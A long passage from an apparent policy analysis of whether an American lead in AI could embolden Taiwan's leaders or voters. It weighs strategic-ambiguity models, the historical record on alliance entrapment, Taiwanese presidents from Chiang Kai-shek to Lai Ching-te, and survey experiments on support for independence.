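Benson treats an ambiguous promise as a public commitment to intervene with some probability. In the earlier example, with *k* at 0.8, Taipei refrains as long as it puts the chance of American intervention below 62.5 percent. Suppose Beijing would gain 20 from a war if the United States stayed out and lose 40 if the United States joined. Beijing would hold back if it put the chance of intervention above a third. Any probability between about 33 and 62 percent would then restrain both governments.

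Suppose an American AI lead raises *k* to 0.95 and doubles Beijing's loss from fighting Americans to 80. Beijing would then hold back if the chance of American intervention were above 20 percent, and Taipei would move if it were above about 53 percent. Washington could still restrain both by keeping the chance between those figures, but a 60 percent chance, which was safe before, would now lead Taipei to move. On these numbers, a stronger America should promise Taiwan less, because a smaller chance of intervention would be enough to deter Beijing, though a president proud of American AI may want to promise more.

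*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* (Stanca and Porcellacchia, 2023) models a policy that leaves the odds of American intervention unknown. It uses ambiguity in the sense of Daniel Ellsberg, who showed that people tend to dislike bets with unknown odds. A government that dislikes such bets may plan for the worst case, which for Beijing is that the United States fights and for Taipei is that it stays out. Stanca and Porcellacchia find that this kind of ambiguity deters best, whereas neutrality invites Chinese aggression and a firm promise creates moral hazard.

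Suppose *r* is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.8. A pessimistic Taipei assumes 0.3, expects to lose 15.2 and refrains, while a pessimistic Beijing assumes 0.8. If American AI made a Taiwanese president optimistic, he would also assume 0.8, expect to lose only 7.2 and go ahead. In this model, ambiguity restrains Taipei because Taipei assumes the worst, and confidence in an AI lead could weaken that pessimism.

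In the same model, however, Washington has a reason to want the lead. A great power can use strategic ambiguity only if it is sufficiently stronger than its rival. Once China is about as powerful as the United States and can offer guarantees of its own, Washington has to commit firmly to stop Taiwan from changing sides. Stanca and Porcellacchia thought in 2023 that this explained why the United States was about to abandon strategic ambiguity. Trump has not made that commitment, so their forecast has not come true so far. On their reasoning, an AI lead that restored a clear military advantage would make ambiguity easier to keep. But their example of moral hazard is lower Taiwanese spending on defence, and a policy that prevents free-riding might not be the best one for preventing a provocation.

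It also matters whether Taiwan could change sides. Benson thinks it could not, since the United States is its only possible defender and Taipei could not punish Washington for staying out. If so, Washington can be vague without much risk. Glaser's warning about Taiwanese fears of abandonment suggests that vagueness does harm even when no other protector is available.

An overly firm promise could also provoke Beijing directly. Mei and Liu, in *Deterrence Through Ambiguity*, find that deterrence is strongest when a defender is clearly ready to fight now but leaves its future commitment uncertain. An aggressor determined enough to change the status quo will wait only if its prospects might improve, and a permanent commitment removes that possibility. An American AI lead that looked permanent could have the same effect on Beijing, even if Taipei did nothing new.

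### How often allies have dragged America into war

The historical record is more reassuring than the theory. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined every American military conflict since 1948, when the United States signed its first peacetime alliance, to see how far formal commitments had driven American involvement. Over 65 years, with more than 60 allies, he found five cases in which alliances appeared to have drawn the country in: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in those cases, other motives mattered, or American officials limited their support, or allies held the United States back.

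Beckley also found at least four conflicts in which alliances stopped the United States from escalating, and seven in which it broke a commitment or kept an ally from attacking someone else. He blames American overreach on the country's own leaders, who he says exaggerated threats and underestimated the burdens of war. If he is right, a president who overrates American AI may be a bigger danger than a reckless ally.

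The political scientist Daniel Drezner considered Vietnam a rather large exception to Beckley's rule, according to The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances*, but he accepted that alliances were not the main reason for American overcommitment. For Taiwan, which cases are on the list matters more than how many there are, because two of the five arose in the Taiwan Strait, the second long after the defence treaty had ended. An average over 60 allies may therefore understate the risk from Taiwan.

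Six years later, a RAND review of the research, *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021), reached similar conclusions. It reports that concern for America's reputation, or a habit of treating allies' interests as its own, helped bring the United States into wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and into two lesser conflicts in the Taiwan Strait. But it found no case that scholars had identified as entrapment in war, in which an American commitment emboldens an ally to act aggressively and the United States then fights to defend it.

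The absence of any such case in some seventy years is good evidence that entrapment is uncommon, but it cannot show that the risk is negligible. If each year were an independent trial, seventy years without a case would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a risk as high as 4 percent a year across all American allies together. That would be a high risk if the war were with China.

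Studies of many countries can better show whether promises change behaviour, because they include allies whose risks never led to an American war. In his chapter *Evidence of Moral Hazard in Military Alliances*, Benson sorts alliances by what they promise and estimates whether each type makes a leader who is dissatisfied with the status quo more likely to start a conflict with the adversary the alliance names. The focus on dissatisfied leaders is sensible, since a government content with the status quo has little use for protection beyond defence. In *Ally provocateur*, Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013) likewise hold that some alliances can make their own members more likely to start conflicts. Priebe and colleagues add that states whose alliances contain conditions have generally been less likely to start conflicts.

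Selection weakens all of these results, because protectors who worry about entrapment write escape clauses and prefer cautious partners. The United States did ally itself with some states that it considered risky, but it gave them conditional terms. Entrapment may be rare because protectors have managed moral hazard well, in which case the data understate the danger of a promise made without these precautions. Selection may also make conditional alliances look safer than they are, since a government with no plans to attack anyone gives up little by accepting a condition.

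But protectors do not always choose cautious partners. Benson, Bentley and Ray argue that states that want peace may knowingly ally with partners that want to change the status quo. Taiwan also has no treaty with an escape clause. Washington's main safeguard is its refusal to say what it would do. If confidence in AI led a president to abandon that refusal without adding another safeguard, the record since 1948 would be a poor guide to what would follow.

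### Promises that lapse after a provocation

Conditional commitments are the standard remedy for moral hazard and the most common kind of alliance promise. Benson counted 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to their members. Of these, 139 promised defence only if an outsider started the conflict, 74 promised it whatever happened, and 46 left open whether the allies would fight.

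In principle, a conditional promise can both deter Beijing and restrain Taipei, even if the condition isn't fully believable. Taipei holds back as long as it thinks the chance of rescue after a provocation is below the limit worked out above. That limit falls as *k* rises, so Washington has to make its threat to stay out more convincing as American technology improves.

A condition also has to refer to something people can observe. Benson finds that the best form of promise depends partly on how well the protector can see who started the fighting. His example is the small islands just off the Chinese coast that Taiwan's government held in the 1950s. Skirmishes there were frequent and hard to monitor, and the Eisenhower administration kept its promise to defend them vague, although it committed firmly to defending Taiwan itself. AI might help by tracking ships and missiles more closely, but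 it would not settle whether a new textbook, a presidential speech or a constitutional amendment counted as provocation, and it could make it harder to establish who was responsible for a cyberattack.

The more serious difficulty is that Washington may be unable to stand aside. Suppose that Taipei held a referendum on a new constitution against American advice, and China responded with a blockade. The American promise would have lapsed, but the United States would still want to keep the chip factories out of Chinese hands, and Japan and South Korea would still be watching to see whether it protected its friends. Priebe and colleagues find that concern for this kind of reputation has helped draw the United States into conflicts before. A Taiwanese president who understood this could give the condition little weight, and an American AI lead would encourage him to, because it would make intervention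 less risky for the president who had threatened to stay out.

Washington could instead act before a crisis, when refusing help would do it less harm. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* recommends pairing any clearer American pledge with demands for defence reforms and with limits on what each side says in public. The limits on public statements bear more closely on the danger of provocation than the reforms, which deal mainly with free-riding. The United States could also delay weapons or economic aid when Taipei ignored its advice. According to Priebe and colleagues, it has used such aid to try to restrain other partners, with mixed success.

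## How Taiwan's leaders have acted under American protection

Taiwan's history is a more direct test of the moral hazard claim than averages over dozens of alliances. American protection began in June 1950, when President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the strait. Stares and Sacks explain in *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last* that the fleet was there both to keep Mao Zedong from invading Taiwan and to keep Chiang Kai-shek, the KMT leader who had fled there, from attacking the mainland. If protection makes Taiwanese leaders reckless, they should have taken more risks when they felt surer of American help, and fewer after Washington warned them off.

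### Chiang Kai-shek and the offshore islands

Chiang meant to win back the mainland he had lost in 1949. His government, which Americans called the Nationalists, still held some small islands within a few miles of the Chinese coast, chiefly Quemoy (now usually called Kinmen) and Matsu. Communist artillery began shelling Quemoy in September 1954. In *Memorandum Prepared by the Secretary of State*, written that month, John Foster Dulles concluded that nobody could hold Quemoy indefinitely without a general war against China. He added that Quemoy could be the issue to fight over if the United States wanted such a war.

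On 2 December 1954 Chiang got the defence treaty he wanted. It covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores. The two governments could add other territory only by agreement, according to the joint announcement reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *United States* (1954). Chiang knew that this left out the offshore islands. A State Department record of a White House meeting shows that his foreign minister asked Eisenhower for some assurance of logistic support for the troops defending them.

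Dulles wanted the treaty to restrain Chiang as well as protect him. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President*, he assured Eisenhower that the terms would not let the Nationalists involve the United States in a war with Communist China. He was relying on an exchange of notes, dated 10 December, that would accompany the treaty. The agreed draft, which he sent to Taipei in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China*, made any use of force from Nationalist territory "a matter of joint agreement", except for emergency action that was clearly self-defence. It also barred either side from moving jointly built forces off Taiwan without the other's consent if doing so would substantially weaken the island. Unlike a conditional commitment, the notes gave Washington a veto before any provocation took place.

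Communist forces took one of the outlying islands in January 1955, and the US Navy helped Chiang evacuate the Dachen group the next month. That April Eisenhower sent two envoys to persuade him to leave Quemoy and Matsu too. Chiang refused, and over the next three years he moved about a third of his army onto the islands. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a 1958 press conference records Dulles calling this "rather foolish" but saying that Washington had acquiesced. By then the build-up had changed American policy, because Dulles had decided that with so many troops on the islands, an attack on them would amount to an attack on Taiwan itself. Chiang had enlarged the American commitment by moving troops, and Washington had never used the say over troop movements that the notes gave it.

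The shelling resumed on 23 August 1958, with about 40,000 rounds on the first day. The fullest account of what followed is Morton Halperin's 1966 RAND study, which was written from classified files and is now in the National Security Archive. On 25 August the White House approved preparations to escort Nationalist supply ships. It also ordered the US commander on Taiwan not to tell Chiang's government about the plans, because officials expected trouble if the Nationalists learned how far the United States would go.

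The next evening Chiang was frightened rather than bold. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Republic of China* (1958), the American ambassador, Everett Drumright, described Chiang's long and intense plea for help in keeping the sea route open. Chiang lacked the assurances he wanted, and Drumright had no authority to give them. Chiang's prime minister took Drumright aside to urge steps to keep the crisis from growing into a large war.

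On 29 August Washington authorized escorts to within three miles of Quemoy and immediately told Taipei. Halperin writes that the Nationalists then grew more confident that the escorts would come and substantially reduced their own efforts to resupply the islands. They also pressed for permission to bomb the mainland. Senior American officials, who had agreed that defending the islands would ultimately take nuclear weapons, had begun to worry that the Nationalists were not doing all they could and might be trying to pull the United States into a major war.

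This episode looks more like moral hazard than any other in Taiwan's record. Under the same leader and in the same crisis, Taiwanese effort fell within about a week as expected American help rose. Communist artillery fire had almost stopped after 2 September, so the supply runs should have become easier. But caution could also explain the drop in effort. CIMSEC's *Working with Dulles*, an insider's account of the crisis, describes resupply under fire as beyond the Nationalist navy, and a commander who expected escorts within days may sensibly have kept his ships in port. The request to bomb the mainland is harder to explain as caution.

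Washington escorted the convoys but got Taipei to agree that neither country's aircraft would fly over the mainland, which ruled out strikes on the guns. By the end of September Eisenhower wanted Chiang to be "more flexible". Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records the president complaining that he disliked fighting on ground someone else had chosen. In October Dulles flew to Taipei, and Chiang publicly renounced force as the means of returning to the mainland, as The Harvard Crimson (1958) reported. Halperin concludes that Chiang failed to draw the United States into a major war but influenced its policy to a surprising degree. American officials had encouraged him to hope for more by insisting that Taiwan's security depended on Quemoy.

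The Hudson Institute draws the opposite lesson, arguing that Mao shelled the islands because the treaty omitted them and that including them would have prevented the crisis. Halperin also thinks Mao was testing an unclear commitment, so the vagueness that helped restrain Chiang probably did invite the shelling. But a clear promise would have committed the United States to defending islands within range of mainland guns, garrisoned by Chiang, who was looking for a way to retake the mainland.

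### Chiang's plan to attack the mainland in 1962

By early 1962 famine had weakened the Communist government, and Chiang thought an uprising was near. In February he told a visiting Pentagon official that he wanted only "tacit agreement" to a counterattack and perhaps some secret logistic support, not American forces. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Republic of China*, Ambassador Drumright thought Chiang was relying on assumptions about the mainland rather than intelligence. But he advised against a flat refusal because it might lead Chiang to set off "on his own on some risky adventure".

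Kennedy (1962), in *Draft Message From President Kennedy to the Assistant Secretary of State*, wanted his envoy Averell Harriman to begin by reminding Chiang that the 1954 notes governed any return to the mainland. Harriman could also bring up the failed landing in Cuba the year before to show what happens when governments act on hope. Chiang was asking for American support to drop teams of 200 men. Washington had already approved teams of 20, but Chiang's government had declined to send them because they were too small to be useful.

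At a White House meeting in March, Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the plan nonsense. The official who wrote the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of the meeting feared that Taipei would stir up its friends in American politics if Kennedy refused outright, but that if he stalled, the United States might commit itself little by little, as it had in Cuba. Kennedy stalled, offering to prepare two transport planes in the United States, train Chinese crews there and decide later. The written instructions, in the State Department's *Memorandum to the Chief of the Central Intelligence Agency Station in Taipei* (1962), limited any single drop under study to 200 men and left Taipei responsible for preparing and carrying it out.

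Beijing took the talk seriously. In the first three weeks of June it rushed more than a hundred thousand troops to the coast opposite Taiwan, according to Alexander's *Clashes on the Frontiers*. On 22 June Harriman told the Soviet ambassador that the United States had no intention, under existing circumstances, of encouraging or supporting an attack. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that he tried to reassure the ambassador by citing Chiang's promise, made in the notes, to take no offensive action without American consent. An American diplomat was to tell the Chinese the same thing in Warsaw the next day.

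That August Harriman (1962), in *Message From the Assistant Secretary of State*, agreed that the embassy should turn down Chiang's request for landing ships and bombers, but without making the refusal final. He allowed only two transport planes on Taiwan, since more might raise Chiang's hopes. Chiang had reportedly talked of resigning to lead a revolutionary movement, which implied that he might stop honouring his government's promises. Harriman wondered whether this was only a threat meant to win American support for the invasion, which Chiang never launched.

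Chiang already wanted to retake the mainland before the Seventh Fleet arrived, but American protection affected how large a plan he thought worth making. He could not carry out any of the large plans without American ships and planes. He also ruled under martial law and, unlike Taiwan's presidents since 1996, never had to ask voters whether they wanted a war.

### Chen Shui-bian and the American rebuke

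Chen, the first president from the DPP, took office in May 2000 with 39 percent of the vote. He promised not to declare independence or change the country's official name as long as Beijing did not intend to use force. In April 2001 President George W. Bush offered Taiwan its largest arms package in years. When asked on television whether the United States had an obligation to defend the island, Bush said yes and added that he would do "whatever it took" to help Taiwan defend itself. No president had publicly made so strong a commitment since the defence treaty ended two decades earlier.

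Chen was slow to use the pledge. In August 2002, fifteen months after it was made, he told a gathering of overseas Taiwanese that there was "one country on each side" of the strait. Two weeks earlier, the Pacific state of Nauru had switched its recognition to Beijing on the day Chen became chairman of his party. Chen had also made offers to Beijing that spring and got little back. Washington repeated that it did not support independence, and Chen sent Tsai Ing-wen, the minister in charge of mainland policy, there to explain that his policy had not changed.

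Chen went further in 2003. In September, trailing in the polls before a presidential election, he called for a new constitution by 2006. In November the opposition-controlled legislature passed a law that largely barred referendums on sovereignty but let the president call a "defensive" referendum when the country faced an external threat. Chen announced that he would hold one on election day. American signals that autumn could well have encouraged him. He had just made an unusually warm and public stopover in New York, where the head of the office that handles Washington's unofficial ties with Taiwan reportedly called Bush his "secret guardian angel".

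Bush sent an envoy to Taipei to object in private. When that did not settle the matter, he objected publicly on 9 December 2003. Sitting beside the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, in the Oval Office, he said that Taiwan's leader seemed willing to change the status quo unilaterally and that the United States opposed this.

Chen kept the referendum but made the questions milder. Voters would decide whether Taiwan should buy more anti-missile weapons if China kept its missiles aimed at the island, and whether it should seek talks with Beijing. Both questions failed in March 2004 because only about 45 percent of voters voted on them. Chen won re-election by fewer than 30,000 votes out of some 13 million. In his second inaugural address, he proposed to leave sovereignty, territory, and unification or independence out of his constitutional reform.

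Chen kept testing Washington after Bush had turned on him, which suggests that he was not acting mainly out of trust in Bush. In 2006 he shut down a dormant council on unification, though he accepted softer wording under American pressure. In 2007 he campaigned for a referendum on joining the United Nations under the name Taiwan. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice called the referendum "provocative", and it too failed for lack of turnout, in March 2008. By then Chen knew that Washington was angry with him, but he also faced a corruption scandal and a party base that he needed to hold together.

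The record still shows some moral hazard. Chen may have believed, probably rightly, that the United States would not let China conquer Taiwan over a referendum about missiles, and a rebuke does not remove that belief. But the belief affected how large his steps were much more than how much he wanted to take them, and the timing of that desire fits the electoral calendar fairly well.

### Ma Ying-jeou and Tsai Ing-wen

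Chen's successors also had American support but took far fewer risks with Beijing. Ma Ying-jeou of the KMT, president from 2008 to 2016, promised no unification, no independence and no use of force. His government signed more than twenty agreements with Beijing, and in 2015 he met Xi in Singapore, the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since the civil war. The United States announced well over $10 billion in arms sales to Taiwan while he was president. If anything, Ma's fault was free-riding, since he had pledged to spend 3 percent of national income on defence and spent about 2 percent. He might answer that Taiwan could spend less because he had made an attack less likely.

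Tsai Ing-wen's record is harder to reconcile with the view that American promises make Taipei reckless. She belonged to Chen's party and led Taiwan from 2016 to 2024. During her presidency, Joe Biden said four times that the United States would defend the island, and the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taipei. Her party held a majority in the legislature until her last few months in office. Tsai refused to endorse Beijing's view that Taiwan belongs to one China, and she told the BBC in 2020 that the country didn't need to declare independence because it was already independent under its existing name. But she did not propose a new constitution or a change to the name. She lengthened conscription from four months to a year.

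Chinese military activity near Taiwan rose despite her caution. Templeman dates the rise to her inauguration, before she had done anything to the island's legal status, so Beijing was reacting to who governed in Taipei. He also reports that Taiwanese who trust the United States to come to their defense are far more willing to accept burdens such as longer military service, the opposite of what a simple theory of free-riding would predict.

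### What it would take to change the constitution

Tsai would have struggled to deliver formal independence even if she had been bolder. The current rules for constitutional amendments date from 2005, when Chen was president and both big parties agreed to them. At least three quarters of the legislature must attend, and three quarters of those present must approve the amendment. After six months' public notice, it goes to a referendum, where more than half of all eligible voters must vote for it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

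If all 113 legislators attend, an amendment needs 85 votes, so any 29 of them can stop it. The DPP has 51 seats and the KMT has 52.

Taiwan has tried this procedure once, to lower the voting age from 20 to 18, an issue much less contentious than sovereignty. The legislature approved the amendment 109 to 0 in March 2022, and all the main parties backed it in the referendum that November. About 5.6 million people voted yes and 5.0 million voted no, but the amendment failed because it needed some 9.6 million yes votes.

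No presidential candidate has ever won the votes of half of Taiwan's eligible voters. Tsai received the most votes of any candidate, 8.17 million in 2020, which was about 42 percent of eligible voters. In the local elections of November 2026, its best since 2014, the DPP received just over six million votes.

The amendment procedure makes a sudden legal break very unlikely, however safe Taiwan's leaders feel. It also gives at least six months' warning, which Washington could use to talk Taipei out of an amendment and Beijing could use to prepare an attack. But a president can give a speech, hold an advisory vote or rename an agency without changing the constitution, and all of Chen's provocations were smaller acts of this kind. Beijing could still invoke its Anti-Secession Law over them.

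### Lai Ching-te in 2025 and 2026

Lai faces the same limits as Tsai did, and has less power than she had. He won in 2024 with 40 percent of the vote, and his party lost its majority in the legislature. In his inaugural address he said that the ROC and the PRC were not subordinate to each other, as Tsai had. In March 2025 he went further than she had and called China a "foreign hostile force" under Taiwanese law. About three weeks later, China held large military exercises around the island. That June he began a series of lectures on national unity by arguing that Taiwan was of course a country.

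Voters gave Lai little encouragement. In July and August 2025, civic groups with DPP support forced recall votes against 31 KMT legislators. The recalls could have given Lai's party a majority in the legislature, but all 31 legislators kept their seats.

That November Lai proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion, about $40 billion, over eight years, for missiles, air defence, drones and AI-assisted command systems. The KMT and its smaller ally, the Taiwan People's Party, kept the bill off the floor into 2026 and drafted versions worth roughly a third as much. The opposition said it would not sign a blank cheque, and complained about American weapons that Taiwan had bought but not received. Some of this may be free-riding, since a party that expected American rescue would have less reason to pay for defence. But a party might also resist paying because it doubted the weapons would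 ever arrive, or simply wanted to deny Lai a success.

Lai had reason to doubt American help, because Washington was pressing him to spend more on defense and Trump was holding back arms. He responded by trying to buy more weapons, and he did not ask for any change in Taiwan's legal status. A leader made complacent by American strength would be unlikely to act this way.

The elections of 28 November 2026 strengthened Lai. His party went from governing five cities and counties to ten, though the KMT kept Taipei. *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* (Wu, 2026) reported that the campaign was mostly about local matters such as social welfare. The results therefore gave Lai no mandate on China. In the Council on Foreign Relations article on the results, Sacks puts Lai's approval above 50 percent and says the economy is on course to grow by more than 13 percent. He expects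 Lai to seek closer ties with Washington without courting or antagonizing Beijing. He argues that a confident Lai will have less need to use cross-strait issues to energize his supporters.

### Why some leaders pushed and others did not

Sacks's point about Lai also fits Chen's record. Chen pushed hardest in 2003 and again in 2007, when he was behind in the polls or in trouble at home. Ma and Tsai each won two comfortable victories by appealing to voters in the middle, and neither needed a fight over the constitution. In these cases political weakness led to provocations, so confidence, including any that came from American strength, would be as likely to reduce them as to increase them. This pattern does not explain Chiang, who did not face competitive elections.

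Changing identity only partly explains how Taiwan's presidents have acted. A growing share of people on the island think of themselves as Taiwanese and not Chinese, and no president can ignore them. But more people felt that way under Tsai than under Chen, and Tsai was the more careful of the two. A thirty-year change in identity can explain the language that every DPP president now uses about sovereignty, but not why Chen held a referendum when he did.

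Fear of abandonment better explains the risks Taiwan's leaders took, at least in the early decades. Chiang refused to give up Quemoy partly because he thought its loss would break morale on Taiwan, and in August 1958 he begged for American ships because he was afraid of losing it. Fear also led to the most dangerous thing Taiwan did after him, which was to work secretly on nuclear weapons as the United States moved towards Beijing in the 1970s. Taipei gave up for good only in 1988, when an insider defected and Washington forced it to close the programme. An American lead in AI might remove one motive for such risks if it convinced Taipei that Taiwan would not have to fight alone.

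Five leaders are too few to separate the effect of American support from everything else that differed between them. Still, the record counts against the strongest version of the moral hazard claim, since American support under Tsai was at least as strong as under Chen and the island came no nearer to formal independence. The record supports the claim better on smaller matters. Chiang relaxed his efforts when he expected escorts, and he used his garrisons to widen a promise Washington had tried to keep narrow.

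None of these leaders believed that American technology had made the island safe, so what follows is extrapolation. Tsai is the closest example, and her record suggests that a Taiwanese president who trusted American AI would not try to change the constitution. Smaller steps are more likely. Such a president might speak more bluntly about sovereignty, hold a symbolic referendum when facing a difficult election, or put AI-guided weapons on Kinmen, where China could hardly attack them without starting a larger war. Legislators who thought American machines would do the fighting might also trim the defence budget.

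Washington would find some of these actions easier to stop than others. Kennedy could stop Chiang from attacking the mainland by withholding landing ships, and a future American president could restrain Taiwan in much the same way if its drones depended on American software and satellites. But Taiwan can hold a referendum without American equipment, so Bush could only disapprove publicly of Chen's. His disapproval mattered because many Taiwanese voters feared losing American protection. If voters believed that AI had made the United States certain to defend Taiwan and certain to win, they would have less reason to punish a Taiwanese president for ignoring the next rebuke.

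## What surveys show about American backing and support for independence

Taiwan has elected its presidents directly since 1996, so American strength could also make Taipei bolder by changing what voters want. If people who felt sure of American help were keener on formal independence, candidates would have a reason to offer it.

Ordinary polls can't settle whether American backing raises support for independence. According to the Network for Strategic Analysis' *The Risks of Ambiguity*, Taiwanese who believe in American credibility tend to be DPP supporters who already favour independence, and either view could have come first. Researchers have therefore run experiments, giving randomly chosen groups different information about American support and comparing their answers.

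### Maps of aircraft near Taiwan

Between 29 October and 10 November 2020, researchers in Taiwan showed 600 people online a map of the island's air defence identification zone, the airspace in which its military tracks approaching aircraft. One group then saw recent positions of American military aircraft on the map, another saw Chinese aircraft, and a control group saw neither.

The results, published in The China Quarterly, are the most direct evidence that American power makes Taiwanese voters bolder. Support for independence was 9.7 percentage points higher among people who saw American aircraft than in the control group. They also thought American troops were more likely to help if a declaration of independence led to a Chinese attack, by 0.32 points on a six-point scale. Seeing Chinese aircraft did not lower support for independence. The control group already rated the chance of an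 attack after a declaration at 4.5 out of 6, so people may have learned little from the Chinese map.

The researchers counted respondents as supporting independence if they wanted it immediately, or if they wanted to keep the status quo for now and move towards independence later. Someone who wants independence "later" may be content to leave the constitution alone for decades. The respondents were younger and better educated than the Taiwanese public. Each saw one map once, so the researchers caution that the effect may have been temporary. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference like this is nine or ten points, so the true effect could be close to zero or close to twenty points.

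It is also doubtful that people became bolder mainly because they expected the United States to rescue them. The researchers estimated that greater belief in American intervention accounted for 13 percent of the map's effect. The Chinese map also raised belief in American help, by 0.25 points, without significantly raising support for independence. Most of the effect probably came from something else, perhaps a general sense that the United States was on Taiwan's side. People would still have become bolder, but little of that change would be moral hazard.

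### Promises before and after an attack

*The Ambiguity of Strategic Clarity* (Johnston, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) reports a November 2020 experiment that varied what Washington said it would do. The researchers asked a random sample of Taiwanese how likely they would be to support independence if China used force. About 39 percent were likely to when American help was uncertain, and about 47 percent when it was certain. But in this scenario China has already attacked, so declaring independence could no longer bring on the war. Some of those people might well oppose a declaration in peacetime.

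A year earlier the same team had asked people how willing they would be to fight after a Chinese attack. Respondents were more willing if the United States had come to Taiwan's defence, and less willing if Taiwan had declared independence beforehand. So even with American forces fighting alongside Taiwan, a president who provoked a war would have fewer people willing to fight than one who had been attacked without cause.

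Son and Lee (2024), in *The Impacts of US Foreign Policy on Taiwanese Public Support for Independence*, surveyed 900 Taiwanese using six scenarios, in which China either coerced Taiwan with a military build-up or struck it, and the United States promised to defend the island, abandoned it or stayed ambiguous. Most people preferred the status quo in every scenario. Incheon National University's *Revealing How U.S. Foreign Policy Affects Taiwanese Public Support for Independence* (2026), a summary from Lee's employer, reports that 73 percent did so under coercion and 68 percent after strikes.

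Under coercion, an American promise of defence raised support for independence and abandonment lowered it. After strikes, according to Incheon National University, support rose when Washington stayed ambiguous and fell when it committed itself to either defence or abandonment. Son and Lee's abstract instead emphasises that few people backed independence after a direct attack, regardless of Washington's position.

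The reversal is hard to reconcile with Johnston and colleagues' finding that support for independence after an attack rose when American help was certain. The scenarios differed, and chance may have played a part. If each of the 900 people read only one scenario, about 150 answered each, and a gap of less than about ten points between two groups could be due to chance. The result under coercion is more useful here because China already coerces Taiwan, and the worry about an AI lead concerns what Taipei would do before a war.

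Lee suggests that Washington promise to defend Taiwan against unprovoked aggression but stay out if a Taiwanese claim to independence triggered the attack. As with other conditional commitments, Taipei may not believe that Washington would stay out. None of the six scenarios included such a promise, so the experiment can't show how Taiwanese people would react to one. Respondents were less willing to fight after a declaration of independence, which gives the idea some indirect support because many Taiwanese seem to draw the same distinction.

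### What happened when confidence rose and fell

Experiments measure people's views only minutes after they read something. Joe Biden's public pledges to defend Taiwan allowed a longer but less controlled test. *Strategic Clarity and Taiwanese Citizens' Confidence in the US Security Commitment* (Cheng and Wang 2024) used a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, and found that the pledges raised confidence in American protection. Overall confidence still fell between 2021 and 2022. Illinois State University, where Wang teaches, attributes the fall to the people most likely to be emboldened, supporters of independence, who seem to have lowered their expectations after watching how the United States helped Ukraine.

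Taiwanese confidence in American backing has fallen further under Trump. The share who believe American forces would defend the island dropped by about ten points after his election, according to APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*, an account of a talk at Stanford. Wang, Cheng and Hsiao (2026) also link the growing doubt to his transactional approach to foreign policy. Brookings' *How partisan is Taiwan's security debate?* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 1,195 voters in which 24 percent called the United States a trustworthy ally. About 35 percent thought it was likely to help Taiwan if China attacked, and about 40 percent thought it was unlikely to.

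Support for independence did not rise with Biden's pledges or fall with Trump's return, as it should have if American backing strongly affected it. *Taiwan Independence vs. Unification with the Mainland* (2026), from the Election Study Center, National Chengchi University, is the standard long-run series. Its latest surveys, from January to June 2026, put support for the status quo at 60.5 percent, for independence now or later at 26.5 percent and for unification at 6.9 percent. The Japanese political scientist Ogasawara Yoshiyuki points out that support for independence passed 30 percent in 2019 and 2020, before Biden took office, and has stayed at about 25 or 26 percent since 2023. He thinks the peak may have been a reaction to a speech by Xi and the suppression of protests in Hong Kong. If he is right, Chinese behaviour affected Taiwanese opinion more than American promises did.

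Too much else happened in those years to rule out a small effect from American backing. The stable total also includes many people who could still change their minds. Li (2026), in *統或獨？6成民眾選「維持現狀」* ("Unification or independence? Sixty percent choose the status quo"), reports that 34.4 percent of Taiwanese want to keep the status quo forever and 25.5 percent want to keep it and decide later.

On another measure, opinion has moved towards Beijing. Domino Theory (2026) reports a poll in which 58 percent of respondents could not accept the "one China" principle, down from 72 to 77 percent in four surveys from 2019 to 2023. A different organization ran the 2026 poll, which may account for some of the drop. Still, the drop fits Glaser's warning about fears of abandonment.

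The April 2026 survey is also evidence against free-riding. Among DPP voters, 67 percent expected American help and about 87 percent supported Lai's special defence budget. Among KMT voters, 63 percent were sceptical of American help and only 27 percent supported the budget. Party loyalty probably explains much of both answers, but the voters who most trusted American protection were also the most willing to pay for Taiwan's own defence.

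### Whether American ambiguity is what restrains voters

Political scientists disagree about how to interpret this stability. In *Strategic Ambiguity or Strategic Clarity*, Wang (2025) concludes from twenty years of survey data that American ambiguity remains crucial to peace in the strait, though he thinks Washington can adjust it without giving a clear guarantee.

James Lee, a researcher at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, doubts that ambiguity restrains Taiwanese voters. In a survey he describes in *Dispatch from Taiwan* (2023), 43 percent of respondents expected the United States to intervene even if Taiwan had changed the status quo first, yet the vast majority preferred the status quo. He reasons that if fear of being left alone were holding people back, most would want independence but expect no American help after declaring it. He concludes that Taiwanese people innately prefer the status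 quo.

*Is China-Taiwan Rapprochement Possible?*, by Pan, Kastner and Pearson, reviews earlier surveys in which independence was widely popular if Taiwan could have it peacefully, but much less popular if it would mean war. Many people who choose the status quo are therefore choosing it to avoid a war. American help would not remove that reason, because the fighting would still take place on and around Taiwan.

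An AI lead could affect voters differently from a promise of rescue. If voters came to believe that American AI had made China unable to attack, or too frightened to try, they might think Taiwan could become independent peacefully after all. This is an extrapolation, but if it is right, opinion could shift more than the experiments with promises and aircraft suggest.

So far, a general belief in American superiority has not produced wide support in Taiwan for risking war to gain independence. Kafura, Jin and colleagues report in *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait* that 60 percent of Taiwanese in August 2025 considered the United States militarily stronger than China, while 9 percent thought the reverse. Yet only 16 percent wanted Taiwan to move towards independence at the risk of war. To change many minds, an AI lead would have to convince people that war had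 become very unlikely, and believing that America is stronger evidently does not convince them of that.

### Americans are readier to take the risk

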